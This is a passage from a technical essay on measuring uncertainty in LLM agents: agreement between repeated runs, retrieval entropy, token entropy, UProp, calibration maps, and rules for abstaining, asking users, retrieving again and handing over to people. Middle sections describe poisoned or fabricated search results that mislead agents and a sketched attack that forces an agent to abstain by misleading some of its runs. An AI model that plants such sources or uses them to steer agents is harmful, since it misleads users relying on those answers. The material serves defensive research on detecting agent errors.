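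The problem was most visible for Qwen2.5-7B on the 50 airline tasks. It solved one task in all four runs, 18 in only some runs, and 31 in none. Action-edit consistency was about the same on the tasks it never solved (0.50) as on those it sometimes solved (0.46). About 72% of the equivalent pairs were pairs of failures, and about 16% were pairs of successes.

Some measures predicted success worse than chance. Action-set consistency had an AUROC of 0.22, because the runs used more similar sets of tools on tasks where the reference run failed. The AUROC of the agreement measures for this model fell further below chance as the number of repeats rose from one to three. More runs gave a more precise measurement of the agent's consistency, but higher consistency was associated with failure. The reference run succeeded on only ten tasks, so the exact values are uncertain.

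Training can strengthen the same tendency. For instance, when Stoisser and colleagues trained an agent with a fixed reward schedule, its summaries became much more alike but hardly more accurate.

### Tool descriptions as a shared cause

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the tool descriptions while keeping the model fixed. They ran Kimi K2.6 four times on each of 30 problems from AIME 26, a mathematics competition. The model ran inside OpenCode, a harness (a program that manages an agent's model calls, tools and memory).

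With the default setup, 104 of the 120 attempts were correct, and the agent solved every problem at least once. After the researchers removed the tool descriptions and related instructions, 116 attempts were correct. The agent then solved 29 problems in all four attempts and failed the remaining one in all four.

The second agent was more accurate than the default one, but its errors may have been harder to detect. Whenever the default agent got a problem wrong, it also got it right in another attempt, so comparing its four answers would have revealed disagreement each time. The second agent failed on only one problem, and every attempt at it was wrong. Disagreement would have given a warning only if those wrong answers differed from each other. One problem is too few to establish a pattern, but it shows how a more accurate agent's remaining errors can be mainly on problems that every run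 gets wrong.

If the instructions can lead every run to the same error, running the model in different harnesses might expose it. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B without tools and in three harnesses on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The model solved 159 questions without tools, and 175 were solved by at least one of the four systems. This suggests that the model found answers in the harnesses that it missed on its own.

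However, the questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guesses on the 39 questions the model missed would be right about ten times. Each harness solved 8 to 13 of them, close to that number, and failed on 18 to 36 questions the model had solved without tools. The larger total may therefore come mostly from having four attempts instead of one. A better test would compare four harnesses with four runs in a single harness.

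### Low token entropy in wrong runs

Since runs can agree and still be wrong, an agent's developer might look for uncertainty inside each run. Zhou and colleagues measured how spread out the model's next-token predictions were by taking the most likely candidates at each point, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, and calculating the entropy. Unlike disagreement between runs, this measure needs only one run and is conditional on everything the agent has already read.

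In runs of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on mathematics, science and general expert questions, token entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. Some long incorrect runs also had low average entropy.

Oh and colleagues point out that a fall in entropy can be justified, because an agent learns something when it checks a database. Results from Zhou and colleagues show that a similar fall can come before a wrong answer. The tool result may have been irrelevant, for example, or the agent may have misread it. Token entropy could still be lower on average in correct runs, but a low value does not rule out a mistake.

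When a wrong run has low token entropy, resampling from the same point will probably repeat the mistake, so next-action sampling is unlikely to catch it.

### Sources that every run misses

Retrieval uncertainty covers only the sources that at least one run used, so a source that every run missed can't affect it. If five runs all open the page about the town and none opens the page about the ferry, u_ret is zero.

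More runs help if the source is merely hard to find. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of opening the ferry page. Five runs will all miss it 59% of the time, ten runs 35%, and twenty runs 12%. But if the search index doesn't contain the page, every run will miss it.

Xie and colleagues had two annotators classify 500 wrong values from their benchmark. They attributed 14% of the four best models' errors and 12% of the other five models' errors to a failure to find an available authoritative source. These figures describe single attempts, so they don't show how often all the runs would miss the same source. But they suggest that this failure explains only a minority of errors on these tasks.

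A second search index could reveal a page that the first one lacks, but its value depends on how independent the two indexes are. Two search engines that cover the same websites may have the same gaps, and both may list several copies of the same mistaken article. To test this remedy, researchers could take tasks on which an agent is consistently wrong, repeat them with another index, and count how many false agreements disappear. They should also count how many correct agreements disappear, because a worse index would create disagreement too.

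Measured agreement can also mislead when an agent doesn't look anything up. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3 70B was given tasks that involved following citations between scientific papers. Only 8 of its 450 runs retrieved a paper and then followed a reference. If no run uses any source, the candidate set is empty and u_ret is undefined. A program that returns zero in this case would report perfect agreement over the evidence, although the agent had consulted none.

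### False sources that every run trusts

A poisoned source is one that someone has planted or altered to give the agent false information. If every run uses it, it adds nothing to the score. It can also hide disagreement over genuine sources, because it lowers the average as any shared table does.

Signals from inside the model may not help either. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* (2025) reports experiments in which language models answered questions with correct or misleading information in the prompt. The researchers calculated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the logits. Correct information made the models more accurate and more confident, but misleading information often led to wrong answers with high confidence. Semantic energy also relies on logits, so it may also fail to detect a poisoned source. A model might produce a false date with high logits because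 the date is in the page it just read. Ma and colleagues tested questions without such pages, so this is a guess.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often false search results misled agents checking claims. Without false results, the agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one in ten retrieved passages was false, 55.8% when three in ten were false, and 57.9% when half were. These rates exclude cases where the agent declined to give a verdict.

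After testing five models from 2024, the researchers tested five newer ones on up to 100 claims each, with half of the passages false. Error rates ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The newer models averaged 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for the older models under the same conditions, so they were more resistant to false evidence on average but were still often misled.

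These results don't show whether repeated runs would agree. Zhan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for the main experiments and measured errors rather than disagreement. An error rate of 42.5% could arise in two very different ways:

- The false passages mislead every run on 42.5% of the claims and no run on the others. The runs then always agree, and disagreement gives no warning.
- The false passages mislead each run with a probability of 42.5% on every claim. If there are only two possible verdicts, five runs then agree on just 8% of the claims, and disagreement gives a warning on nearly all of them.

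Repeated runs on the same false evidence probably agree on a wrong answer often, but not always. The confident errors in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* suggest that such agreement is common, because a model with a strong preference for one answer will usually repeat it. But the claim that disagreement fails to reveal errors under poisoned retrieval is an inference from separate experiments on errors and confidence. Testing it directly would require several runs at a normal temperature on the same false evidence.

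False sources may also cause disagreement. Zhan and colleagues found that the newer agents visited fabricated papers in 72.7% of runs when these were mixed with real ones. If different runs visit different fabricated papers, u_ret will rise, which may be a useful warning. If they all visit the same one, u_ret will fall. Resistance to false passages did not keep agents from visiting fabricated papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest error rate on claims but visited fabricated papers in 58% of its runs.

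### Forcing an agent to abstain

If an agent abstains when its runs disagree, someone could also stop it from giving a correct answer by misleading only some of the runs.

Suppose a false page has a 20% chance of misleading each run, independently of the others, and every run that isn't misled gives the right answer. If the agent answers only when all three runs agree, it gives the false answer 0.8% of the time and abstains 48% of the time. If it uses five runs and all must agree, it gives the false answer only 0.03% of the time but abstains 67% of the time. Requiring more runs to agree therefore protects better against false answers but makes it easier to stop the agent from answering.

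A score computed over sources, such as u_ret, could rise even if no run bases its answer on the false page. If all five runs use the official ferry record, u_ret is zero. If two of them also open a planted page and reject it, u_ret rises to 0.49. Counting only the sources that an answer relies on would avoid this increase.

That this attack would work is also an inference, since Zhan and colleagues did not test agents with an abstention rule. How much it matters depends on what happens after the agent abstains. The attacker causes a delay and some extra work if a person reviews the case, but prevents the agent from acting if the task is left undone.

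### Conflicts that the answer doesn't mention

Runs can agree on an answer even when each one found evidence against it. Suppose every run opens the page about the town of Harwick, which gives 1931, and the page about the ferry, which gives 1974. If every run answers 1931 without mentioning 1974, answer entropy and u_ret are both zero. Every trajectory contains both dates, but neither score uses the contents of the pages.

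Annotators working with Xie and colleagues called this kind of error "silent source choice". They put 18% of the errors by the four best models, and 14% of those by the other five, in this category. Including errors from missing sources raises these shares to 32% and 26%. Most of the remaining errors were calculation mistakes, unsupported precise figures or answers with the wrong scope.

If a model generally prefers one kind of source, all its runs are likely to choose the same side when sources conflict. Zhan and colleagues found a possible preference for confident wording when they varied only how cautiously a claim was worded. Averaged over five agents, the error rate on true claims was 14.5% with cautious wording and 6.8% with confident wording. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 accounted for the difference, each with error rates of 26.7% and 6.7% respectively. The evidence is slight, because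 these rates would correspond to four errors and one error in fifteen claims. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better with cautious wording. Since models may differ in this preference, a second model might choose the other source and expose the conflict.

A more direct remedy is to record where each piece of evidence came from and whether the sources agree. Xie and colleagues did this for the reference answers in their benchmark. They put each source into one of four levels:

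1. Primary filings, official disclosures and final regulatory rules.
2. Research with a published method, and formal statistical datasets.
3. Reputable media and reports from brokers.
4. Informal or unverified sources.

They also noted whether the sources for each value were consistent, divergent or limited to a single independent view. An agent could keep the same record for its own sources. In the Harwick example, it would mark the two dates as divergent and report both, even though all its runs gave 1931.

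One benchmark task shows what a provenance check might catch. Agents had to find a figure that a company does not disclose. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number and cited an anonymous blog, while Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available. A rule against relying only on fourth-level sources would have stopped Qwen's answer, even if every run had found the same blog. Xie and colleagues used the levels to document the correct answers, but they did not test whether giving agents such a rule reduces errors. A strict rule could also block correct answers found only in informal sources.

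Checking sources can't detect a mistake in how the agent uses them. In another task, the agent had to calculate the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle. The correct calculation multiplies the car division's revenue, 602 billion yuan, by its margin of 20.2% and divides by 4.27 million cars, which gives about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers in the right sources but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan. This should make the result 29% too high, although Xie and colleagues describe it as 34% too low. If five runs made the same mistake, they would agree on the sources and the sources would pass any provenance check, but the answer would still be wrong. To find the error, someone would have to check that the revenue and the margin refer to the same part of the company.

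## When the runs disagree and are right

Suppose a hospital database holds two tables with the same survival times, the clinic's original and a copy for researchers. Three runs of an agent read the original and two read the copy, and all five correctly report a median survival of 14 months. Yet u_ret is 0.971, the highest value possible with five runs and two tables. An agent that abstained based on u_ret alone would decline a question that all five runs answered correctly.

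### Good reasons for runs to differ

Many tasks can be done in more than one valid way. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example from robotics, comparing two methods for deciding how often a robot should stop and replan. AAC calculates entropy over several sampled plans, and DUAC measures the uncertainty around the one plan the robot has chosen. When the task was to put two moka pots on a stove, the sampled plans could start with either pot. AAC's entropy rose well above its level on other tasks, while DUAC's score changed only modestly.

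DUAC carried out an average of 8.83 actions before replanning, against 7.53 for AAC, and so made 14.7% fewer decisions. AAC's more frequent replanning brought no benefit here, since both methods succeeded in 75% of attempts. This result comes from a single robot task, but an agent that can book a hotel and a flight in either order faces the same kind of choice.

In open-ended work, variation can be the aim. If five runs look for objections to a new bridge and each finds objections from a different group of residents, the combined list is more complete than any single one. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) notes that a wide range of paths may be desirable in such tasks but becomes a problem when the outcomes are unstable. High entropy in an agent's choice of tools is similarly ambiguous, because it may mean broad exploration or an inability to find the right tool.

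A question can also have more than one good answer, like the earlier one about mixed-up letters. "When did the Harwick ferry close?" has two, because the steam ferry closed in 1931 and the later one in 1974.

### The chain rule for a whole run

In their survey of agent uncertainty, Lin and colleagues give the entropy of a complete run as

H(a₁…a_T, o₁…o_T | s₀) = Σ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

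Here s₀ is the starting state, aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ is the observation that follows it, and hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t. Each step adds the uncertainty of the action given the history and the uncertainty of the observation given the history and the action.

The action terms alone do not add up to the entropy of the action sequence, because the histories still contain the observations. A developer might drop the observation terms, since they can sample the agent's actions but seldom know how unpredictable a search engine is. Suppose a search engine puts one of two equivalent pages at the top of its results, each half the time, and the agent always opens the top page. Given the history, every action is certain, so the action terms add up to zero. But half the runs open one page and half open the other, so the entropy of the action sequence is 1 bit.

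The action-only sum can be too low but never too high, because knowing the observations can only reduce the average uncertainty about the next action. The sum is exact if the tools always return the same output for the same input, as they did with the fixed documents in Mehta's experiment.

Even the full sum measures only how widely the runs spread, not the chance of success. Lin and colleagues point out that some of this spread may be "benign diversity" among equally valid actions. The hospital agent, for example, is always right despite an entropy of 0.971 bits, while entropy is zero for an agent that makes the same mistake in every run.

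### What a good score should do

Oh and colleagues use a similar sum but include the uncertainty of the request:

U(F) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

F is the whole run, E₀ is the task specification, and O₀ is the user's opening request. At turn i, Aᵢ is the action, Oᵢ is the observation, and Eᵢ is the state of the environment, which includes the log of earlier turns. U can be an entropy or a negative log probability. The first term represents ambiguity in the request separately, whereas the formula from Lin and colleagues takes the starting state as given.

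They also state what a good score should achieve. If r is the reward for a run, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, then for any r₁ > r₂

E[U(F) | r = r₁] < E[U(F) | r = r₂]

Successful runs should have lower uncertainty on average than failed ones, but the sum doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that in half of its tasks, an agent picks at random from four interchangeable tables and always reads the chosen table correctly. In the other half, it finds only one page, which is misleading and always leads it to the same wrong answer. The successful runs then have an entropy of 2 bits, while the failed ones have zero.

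The choice of U matters too. Entropy has one value for all the possible runs of a task, so it can't distinguish a good run from a bad one. The negative log probability varies between runs, but it is higher for unusual choices even when they are correct. If an agent picks the original hospital table 60% of the time and the copy 40% of the time, a run that uses the original scores 0.74 bits and a run that uses the copy scores 1.32.

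On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues tracked the agent's average action uncertainty over each run. This average did not clearly separate successful runs from failed ones. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

### One early split, counted several times

A harmless choice at the start can produce many later differences. Suppose an agent reads four tables in order and gives the same correct answer in all five runs. If only the first table has a duplicate, and the runs split 3–2 between the two copies, they differ at one step. If all four tables have duplicates, and each run stays with the set it started with, the same initial split makes the runs differ at all four steps.

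| Measure | One duplicated table | Four duplicated tables |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the whole run, by the chain rule (bits) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sum of the entropies at each step, ignoring earlier choices (bits) | 0.97 | 3.88 |
| u_ret | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| RSD of two runs that start with different copies | 1 | 2.95 |

The agent makes one uncertain choice in both cases. The chain rule counts it once, because the first table determines the other three. The other measures count its consequences as new disagreement. RSD, the measure from Abichandani and colleagues, adds up differences turn by turn. The table's RSD results are based on the assumption that reading a different copy counts as a contradiction.

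Giving less weight to certain turns could reduce the effect. *GRUET* (2026) compares averaging over all turns with using only the first turns, the last turns or the most uncertain ones. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on coding tasks, such simple statistics helped separate correct runs from incorrect ones. Using only the last turns would remove much harmless variation if agents mostly differ in how they begin, but it could hide the cause of an error, as in the Harwick run that went wrong at its first search.

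### UProp and inherited uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure how much of the uncertainty at one step comes from earlier steps. They divide it into two parts:

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) + Σ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the task, yₜ is the decision at step t, and the sum runs over all the earlier decisions. The first part, intrinsic uncertainty, is what remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second part, extrinsic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the present decision and the earlier ones, or how much knowing them reduces the uncertainty about this one. With four duplicated tables, the second query has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0 and an extrinsic uncertainty of 0.97 bits.

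Calculating the mutual information exactly would require exploring every branch, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp estimates it as follows:

1. At each step, sample ten possible decisions. Carry out one of them and continue until the run ends.
2. Estimate the intrinsic uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gave to the ten samples.
3. For each earlier step, compare the decision the agent carried out with the alternatives. The more they differ, the more uncertainty passes to the present step.
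4. Add both parts over all the steps and adjust for the length of the run.
5. Repeat this for ten runs and average the results.

In step 3, the amount passed on from one earlier decision is −log Σ K(dₙ), where dₙ is the distance between the executed decision and the n-th sample, and K shrinks as the distance grows. The method assumes that similar decisions have similar consequences, and that the environment always responds to the same decisions in the same way.

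Duan and colleagues tested five models on 144 Linux tasks from AgentBench and 200 questions from StrategyQA. They report AUROC gains of 2.3 to 11 percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | UProp | Best baseline (predictive entropy) | Weakest baseline (lexical similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, Linux tasks | 0.771 | 0.748 | 0.679 |
| StrategyQA | 0.628 | 0.593 | 0.518 |

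UProp's 11-point advantage is over the weakest baseline. Its gains over the best baseline, which is UProp's intrinsic part averaged over the steps, were 2.3 and 3.5 points. That baseline did better than UProp for one of the five models on each benchmark.

Removing the extrinsic part, which covers inherited uncertainty, lowered UProp's average AUROC on the Linux tasks from 0.771 to 0.718. The extrinsic part probably contributes less than that drop suggests, because the predictive entropy baseline scored 0.748 without one.

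The theory behind UProp also has a gap. Duan and colleagues argue that the estimate approaches the entropy of the whole run, but their proof adds up H(yₜ | x) for every step. This sum equals the entropy of the run only if the decisions are independent, in which case no step inherits uncertainty from earlier ones. With four duplicated tables, the sum is 3.88 bits instead of 0.97 because it counts a harmless first choice four times.

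The adjustment for length divides the total by the sum, over all steps, of 1 plus the ratio of extrinsic to intrinsic uncertainty. This makes the score a weighted harmonic mean of the intrinsic uncertainties, and the extrinsic part affects only the weights. Suppose the first step has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.9 and inherits none, while the second has an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.1 and inherits 0.9. The total is 1.9 and the divisor is 1 + 10 = 11, so the score is 0.17. The adjustment more than cancels the double counting, and one nearly certain step can give the whole run a low uncertainty score.

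Duan and colleagues also found that extrinsic uncertainty dominates the later steps. The published formula may explain part of this. When all ten samples are identical, an earlier decision should pass on no uncertainty, but the formula gives about 6.9 and adds this amount again for every earlier step. The code may correct for this.

UProp can't separate harmless inherited differences from harmful ones because it compares only the text of decisions. Two Linux commands that count the same files may look very different, while "cancel Friday" and "cancel Sunday" look similar. Duan and colleagues chose string matching because agents' actions are usually short and using a language model for so many comparisons would be too expensive.

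### Merging choices that make no difference

The simplest fix for the hospital example is to treat the two tables as one source, which lowers u_ret from 0.971 to 0. As with duplicate web pages, merging the tables requires comparing their contents, and the rule for matching them has to depend on the question. If the copy rounds survival times to whole years, the tables are interchangeable for counting patients but not for finding median survival in months. Two tables may also differ only in the row needed to answer the question.

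Merging sources by content can also hide whether they are independent, so a log should keep each source's origin even if they are merged for scoring.

For actions, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups sampled responses by what the environment actually executes. If n_u of n samples execute action u, the disagreement is

D = 1 − Σ n_u(n_u − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

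Disagreement is the chance that two samples drawn from the set execute different actions. For a 3–2 split, it is 1 − (6 + 2)/20 = 0.6. In a test with 32 samples at each of 64 decision points, disagreement was zero at 41 points.

This grouping needs a program that can translate each response into an action. It removes differences in wording but still counts reading the original table and reading its copy as different actions. It can also hide a difference that matters later, because two responses may lead to the same action for different reasons, and the agent will reread its reasoning at the next step. Lin and colleagues identify the basic difficulty, which is that judging whether two actions are equivalent, unlike two sentences, requires knowing their consequences for the task as well as their meaning.

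One way to account for consequences is to check where runs reach the same state again after diverging. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that disagreement between complete runs doesn't identify the decision that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns web agents' runs wherever they reach the same state and looks for the last state that a successful run and a failed run shared. For most of the agents, the first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page in 33% to 79% of cases.

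The same alignment could identify harmless detours, since two runs that separate and then return to the same state may have lost only time. The method requires a reliable description of each state, and it compares only the website's state, even though two agents on the same page may have different facts in memory. Finding the wrong branch also requires knowing which run succeeded, so the method is better suited to studying past failures than to warning about new ones.

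Comparing only the outcomes avoids matching individual steps, as in the trajectory equivalence rate. But it needs an accurate judge, and it can discard a useful warning. It would have missed the disagreement among Mehta's Gemini runs that reached the same wrong answer by different paths.

It is more informative to check whether the answer depends on which source a run used. Suppose three runs used the original table and reported 14 months, while two used the copy and reported 41. The mutual information between table and answer is then 0.971 bits, and someone needs to compare the tables. If all five runs report 14 months, the mutual information is zero and the choice of table had no visible effect, although both tables could still be wrong. With only five runs, some association between source and answer will appear by chance, so this check is more useful for deciding what to inspect than for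 setting a threshold.

### Separating an unclear request from an unsure agent

Merging doesn't help when the answers differ because the request is unclear. Lin and colleagues describe a method from Hou and colleagues that compares answers across clarified versions of a request and attributes the disagreement between versions to ambiguity. In terms of entropy,

H(answer) = average H(answer | reading) + I(answer; reading)

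The first term is the doubt that remains once the request is clear, and the second is the part due to ambiguity. Suppose the two readings of the Harwick question, the steam ferry and the later ferry, are equally likely, and the agent runs five times on each:

| Answers for the steam ferry | Answers for the later ferry | Total entropy (bits) | Remaining doubt | Due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
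| 1931 in all five | 1974 in all five | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1931 in four, 1974 in one | 1974 in four, 1931 in one | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1931 in half of many runs | 1974 in half of many runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rows have the same total entropy, but in the first row the agent can answer correctly for either ferry and only needs to find out which one the user meant. In the last row, the agent needs better evidence, and clarifying the question wouldn't help.

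This method can also reveal ambiguity when the agent interprets the question the same way in every run. For example, every run on the original question may return 1974, while runs on the clarified versions return two different answers.

The method needs a good list of readings and an estimate of how likely each one is. If the agent writes the list itself, it may leave out the reading the user intended, and the ambiguity will look like certainty or doubt about the facts. If it invents readings that nobody would intend, a clear question will look ambiguous. A clarified version of the question may also reveal part of the answer, for example by mentioning that the steam ferry closed before the war. The number of runs grows with the number of readings, so four readings with five runs each require twenty.

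Even after the user clarifies the request, the agent still has to choose between valid actions, such as starting with the ferry page or the bridge page. Oh et al. argue that agent tasks are too complex to specify completely, so some of these choices will always remain.

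## Acting on the score and testing it

When the runs disagree strongly, the operator has to decide what the agent should do next. That decision depends on how often such results are wrong, which can't be calculated from the score's formula.

### From a score to an error rate

u_ret is an average of entropies, and its calculation never compares an answer with the truth, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of error. The hospital agent whose runs split between two copies of a table scored 0.971 and was always right. To learn how often an agent is wrong at a given score, someone has to run it on tasks with known answers and count the errors at each level of the score.

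Suppose a developer does this with 80 tasks and sorts them by u_ret into four groups of 20. From the lowest scores to the highest, the agent gets 1, 4, 3 and 8 tasks wrong, so the error rates are 5%, 20%, 15% and 40%. A calibration map converts each score into an estimated error rate. Isotonic regression, a common way to fit one, requires that the estimate never fall as the score rises. The error rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both a rate of 7 in 40, or 17.5%. Because the map keeps the tasks in the same order apart from such ties, it makes the score easier to interpret but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

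The threshold can then follow from the penalties for declining and for answering wrongly. Lin and colleagues give the classic rule for abstention. If the penalty for declining is a fraction λ of the penalty for a wrong answer, the agent should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. If a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily as declining, λ is 0.2 and the agent needs a probability of at least 80%. In the example, it would answer the first three groups and decline the fourth. The 2κ rule of Stoisser and colleagues isn't tied to an error rate in this way.

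A threshold that works in one domain may fail in another. Suppose an agent answers only when u_ret is below 0.5. In both domains below, 80% of the tasks it would get right and 30% of the tasks it would get wrong have a u_ret under 0.5.

| | Clinical database | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent would get right | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Answers delivered | 72 right, 3 wrong | 40 right, 15 wrong |
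| Error rate among delivered answers | 4% | 27% |
| Error rate among declined tasks | 28% | 78% |
| AUROC of the rule | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rule separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both domains, but the news questions are harder, so the clinical answers the agent withheld were about as reliable as the news answers it delivered.

### Abstaining

The simplest response to a high score is to give no answer, as in Mehta's filter, which answers only when three runs agree. If an agent's actions change things, it also matters when the agent stops, because stopping after cancelling a flight but before booking the replacement may be worse than carrying on. Lin and colleagues point out that the usual curves of error rate against coverage don't account for such half-finished work.

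### Asking the user

Asking the user helps when they have the missing information. Lin and colleagues describe one approach in which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce the entropy over what the user might mean, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. If the two Harwick ferries are equally likely, asking which one the user means removes 1 bit of entropy. Asking the user for the closing date doesn't help, because that is what they want to find out.

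A single confidence score doesn't distinguish an unclear request from a difficult task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents state two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how confident the agent is that its next action will help, given its understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent had to ask for clarification when request uncertainty was 0.5 or higher.

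Matsnev tested five models on a simulated shop and on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Half of the requests lacked a detail, such as a product's color or the object to move. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. The score was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about.

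| What the agent stated | Shop: average F1 | Household: average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, which the agent could reread later | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate action confidence and request uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.68 |

Separating the two scores clearly helped, but the absolute results are modest. When half of the requests are unclear, an agent that asks about every request has an F1 of 0.67. Agents with separate scores had a lower F1 on the shop tasks and about the same F1 on the household tasks. However, F1 favors constant asking. An agent that always asks makes the right decision on half of the tasks, while agents with separate scores were right on 68% of the household tasks and 49% of the shop tasks.

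No single threshold suited every model. Increasing it from 0.5 to 0.75 raised DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88 but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking. The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents. Average task success across all the models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, though the difference is small enough to be noise.

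Matsnev ruled out repeated runs as too slow and expensive for interactive use. The results therefore don't show whether comparing answers across clarified versions of a request would identify unclear requests more reliably.

### Retrieving more

Another retrieval helps if the missing evidence exists and the agent can find it. Many agents simply retrieve again whenever their confidence is below a threshold. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested this rule using the confidence that models stated in single runs at temperature 0. The problem is the same for a disagreement score. The procedure was:

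1. For each question, fix a path of three batches of passages that mix the necessary evidence with distractors.
2. Ask the model for an answer and a confidence before any retrieval and again after each batch.
3. On separate questions, fit an isotonic map from stated confidence to accuracy, using only the answers from before retrieval.
4. Replay the stored answers. The agent answers as soon as its confidence reaches 0.7, and otherwise takes the next batch. If its confidence is still too low after the third, it abstains or refers the question elsewhere.
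5. Do this once with the raw confidence and once with the mapped confidence.

Both replays use the same answers and passages, so any difference between them comes from the map. Each cell below gives the result for raw confidence, then for mapped confidence. The last column gives the model's accuracy when it always took all three batches before answering.

| Dataset and model | Right answers, % of all questions | Accuracy when answering, % | Coverage, % | Retrievals per question | Always three retrievals: right, % |
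|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | 42.1 / 46.3 | 42.1 / 83.1 | 100 / 55.7 | 0.07 / 2.44 | 83.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 70.7 / 78.7 | 70.9 / 89.0 | 99.6 / 88.5 | 0.44 / 1.43 | 89.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 60.9 / 75.9 | 60.9 / 79.9 | 99.9 / 95.0 | 0.42 / 1.40 | 87.5 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | 15.9 / 3.3 | 15.9 / 45.5 | 99.7 / 7.3 | 0.26 / 2.92 | 54.9 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6 / 28.9 | 49.9 / 80.3 | 91.4 / 36.0 | 1.16 / 2.59 | 61.7 |
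| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | 41.7 / 38.8 | 43.7 / 59.5 | 95.4 / 65.3 | 1.10 / 2.14 | 60.3 |

The map made the delivered answers more accurate in all six cases. It also made the agents retrieve more and answer less often. The total number of correct answers still rose on HotpotQA but fell on MuSiQue.

Mistral's result on MuSiQue is the most extreme. With the map, the agent used nearly all of its retrievals and then declined 93% of the questions. Its answers after three retrievals were right 54.9% of the time, so it must have had the right answer to at least half of the questions it declined. However, it gave a wrong answer to only 4% of all questions, compared with 84% without the map. Always retrieving three times took about as many retrievals and gave far more right answers, but it got 45% of the questions wrong. It would still be the better policy unless a wrong answer does at least about 1.3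 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Part of the trouble was that the map didn't fit the answers the agent gave after retrieval. Chhikara measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. Before retrieval, the map reduced Mistral's error from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After three retrievals, it increased the error from 15.4 to 23.0 points, and the other two models showed the same reversal. A map from u_ret to error rate fitted on short runs could fail similarly on long ones.

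Even a map that stayed accurate would estimate only whether the current answer is right, not whether another search would help. If an agent is 40% sure that the ferry closed in 1931, another search helps only if the index contains the ferry page, and the 40% is the same whether or not it does. On average, 17.7% of the retrievals turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 3.6% did the reverse. The benefit varied greatly between batches. On HotpotQA, the second batch slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models, while the third raised it by 12 to 17 points.

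Chhikara concludes that an agent needs a separate estimate of what the next retrieval is worth. The argument is convincing, but the experiment didn't measure how well confidence predicts that benefit. It probably does to some extent, since retrieval can correct only a wrong answer. The stored answers could be used to test this directly by counting how often retrieval helped at each level of confidence. The fixed paths also guaranteed that useful passages would turn up, which a live search can't.

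### Handing over

A person should take over when they would do enough better than the agent to justify asking, which is not always when the agent is most likely to fail. Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent hands over a task if its expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and asking as a loss of 0.1. If the agent has a 20% chance of error and the person 2%, handing over has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is less than the agent's 0.20, so the person should take the task. If the agent has a 40% chance of error and the person 35%, handing over has an expected loss of 0.45, which is more than the agent's 0.40, so the agent should keep the task even though it is more likely to fail than in the first case.

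The best time for an agent to hand over to a person is before an action that nobody can undo. Two runs may both have a 40% risk of failure, but a person can prevent a wrong cancellation only in the run that hasn't made it yet. Lin and colleagues therefore favor estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome, though they note that no standard method for this exists yet.

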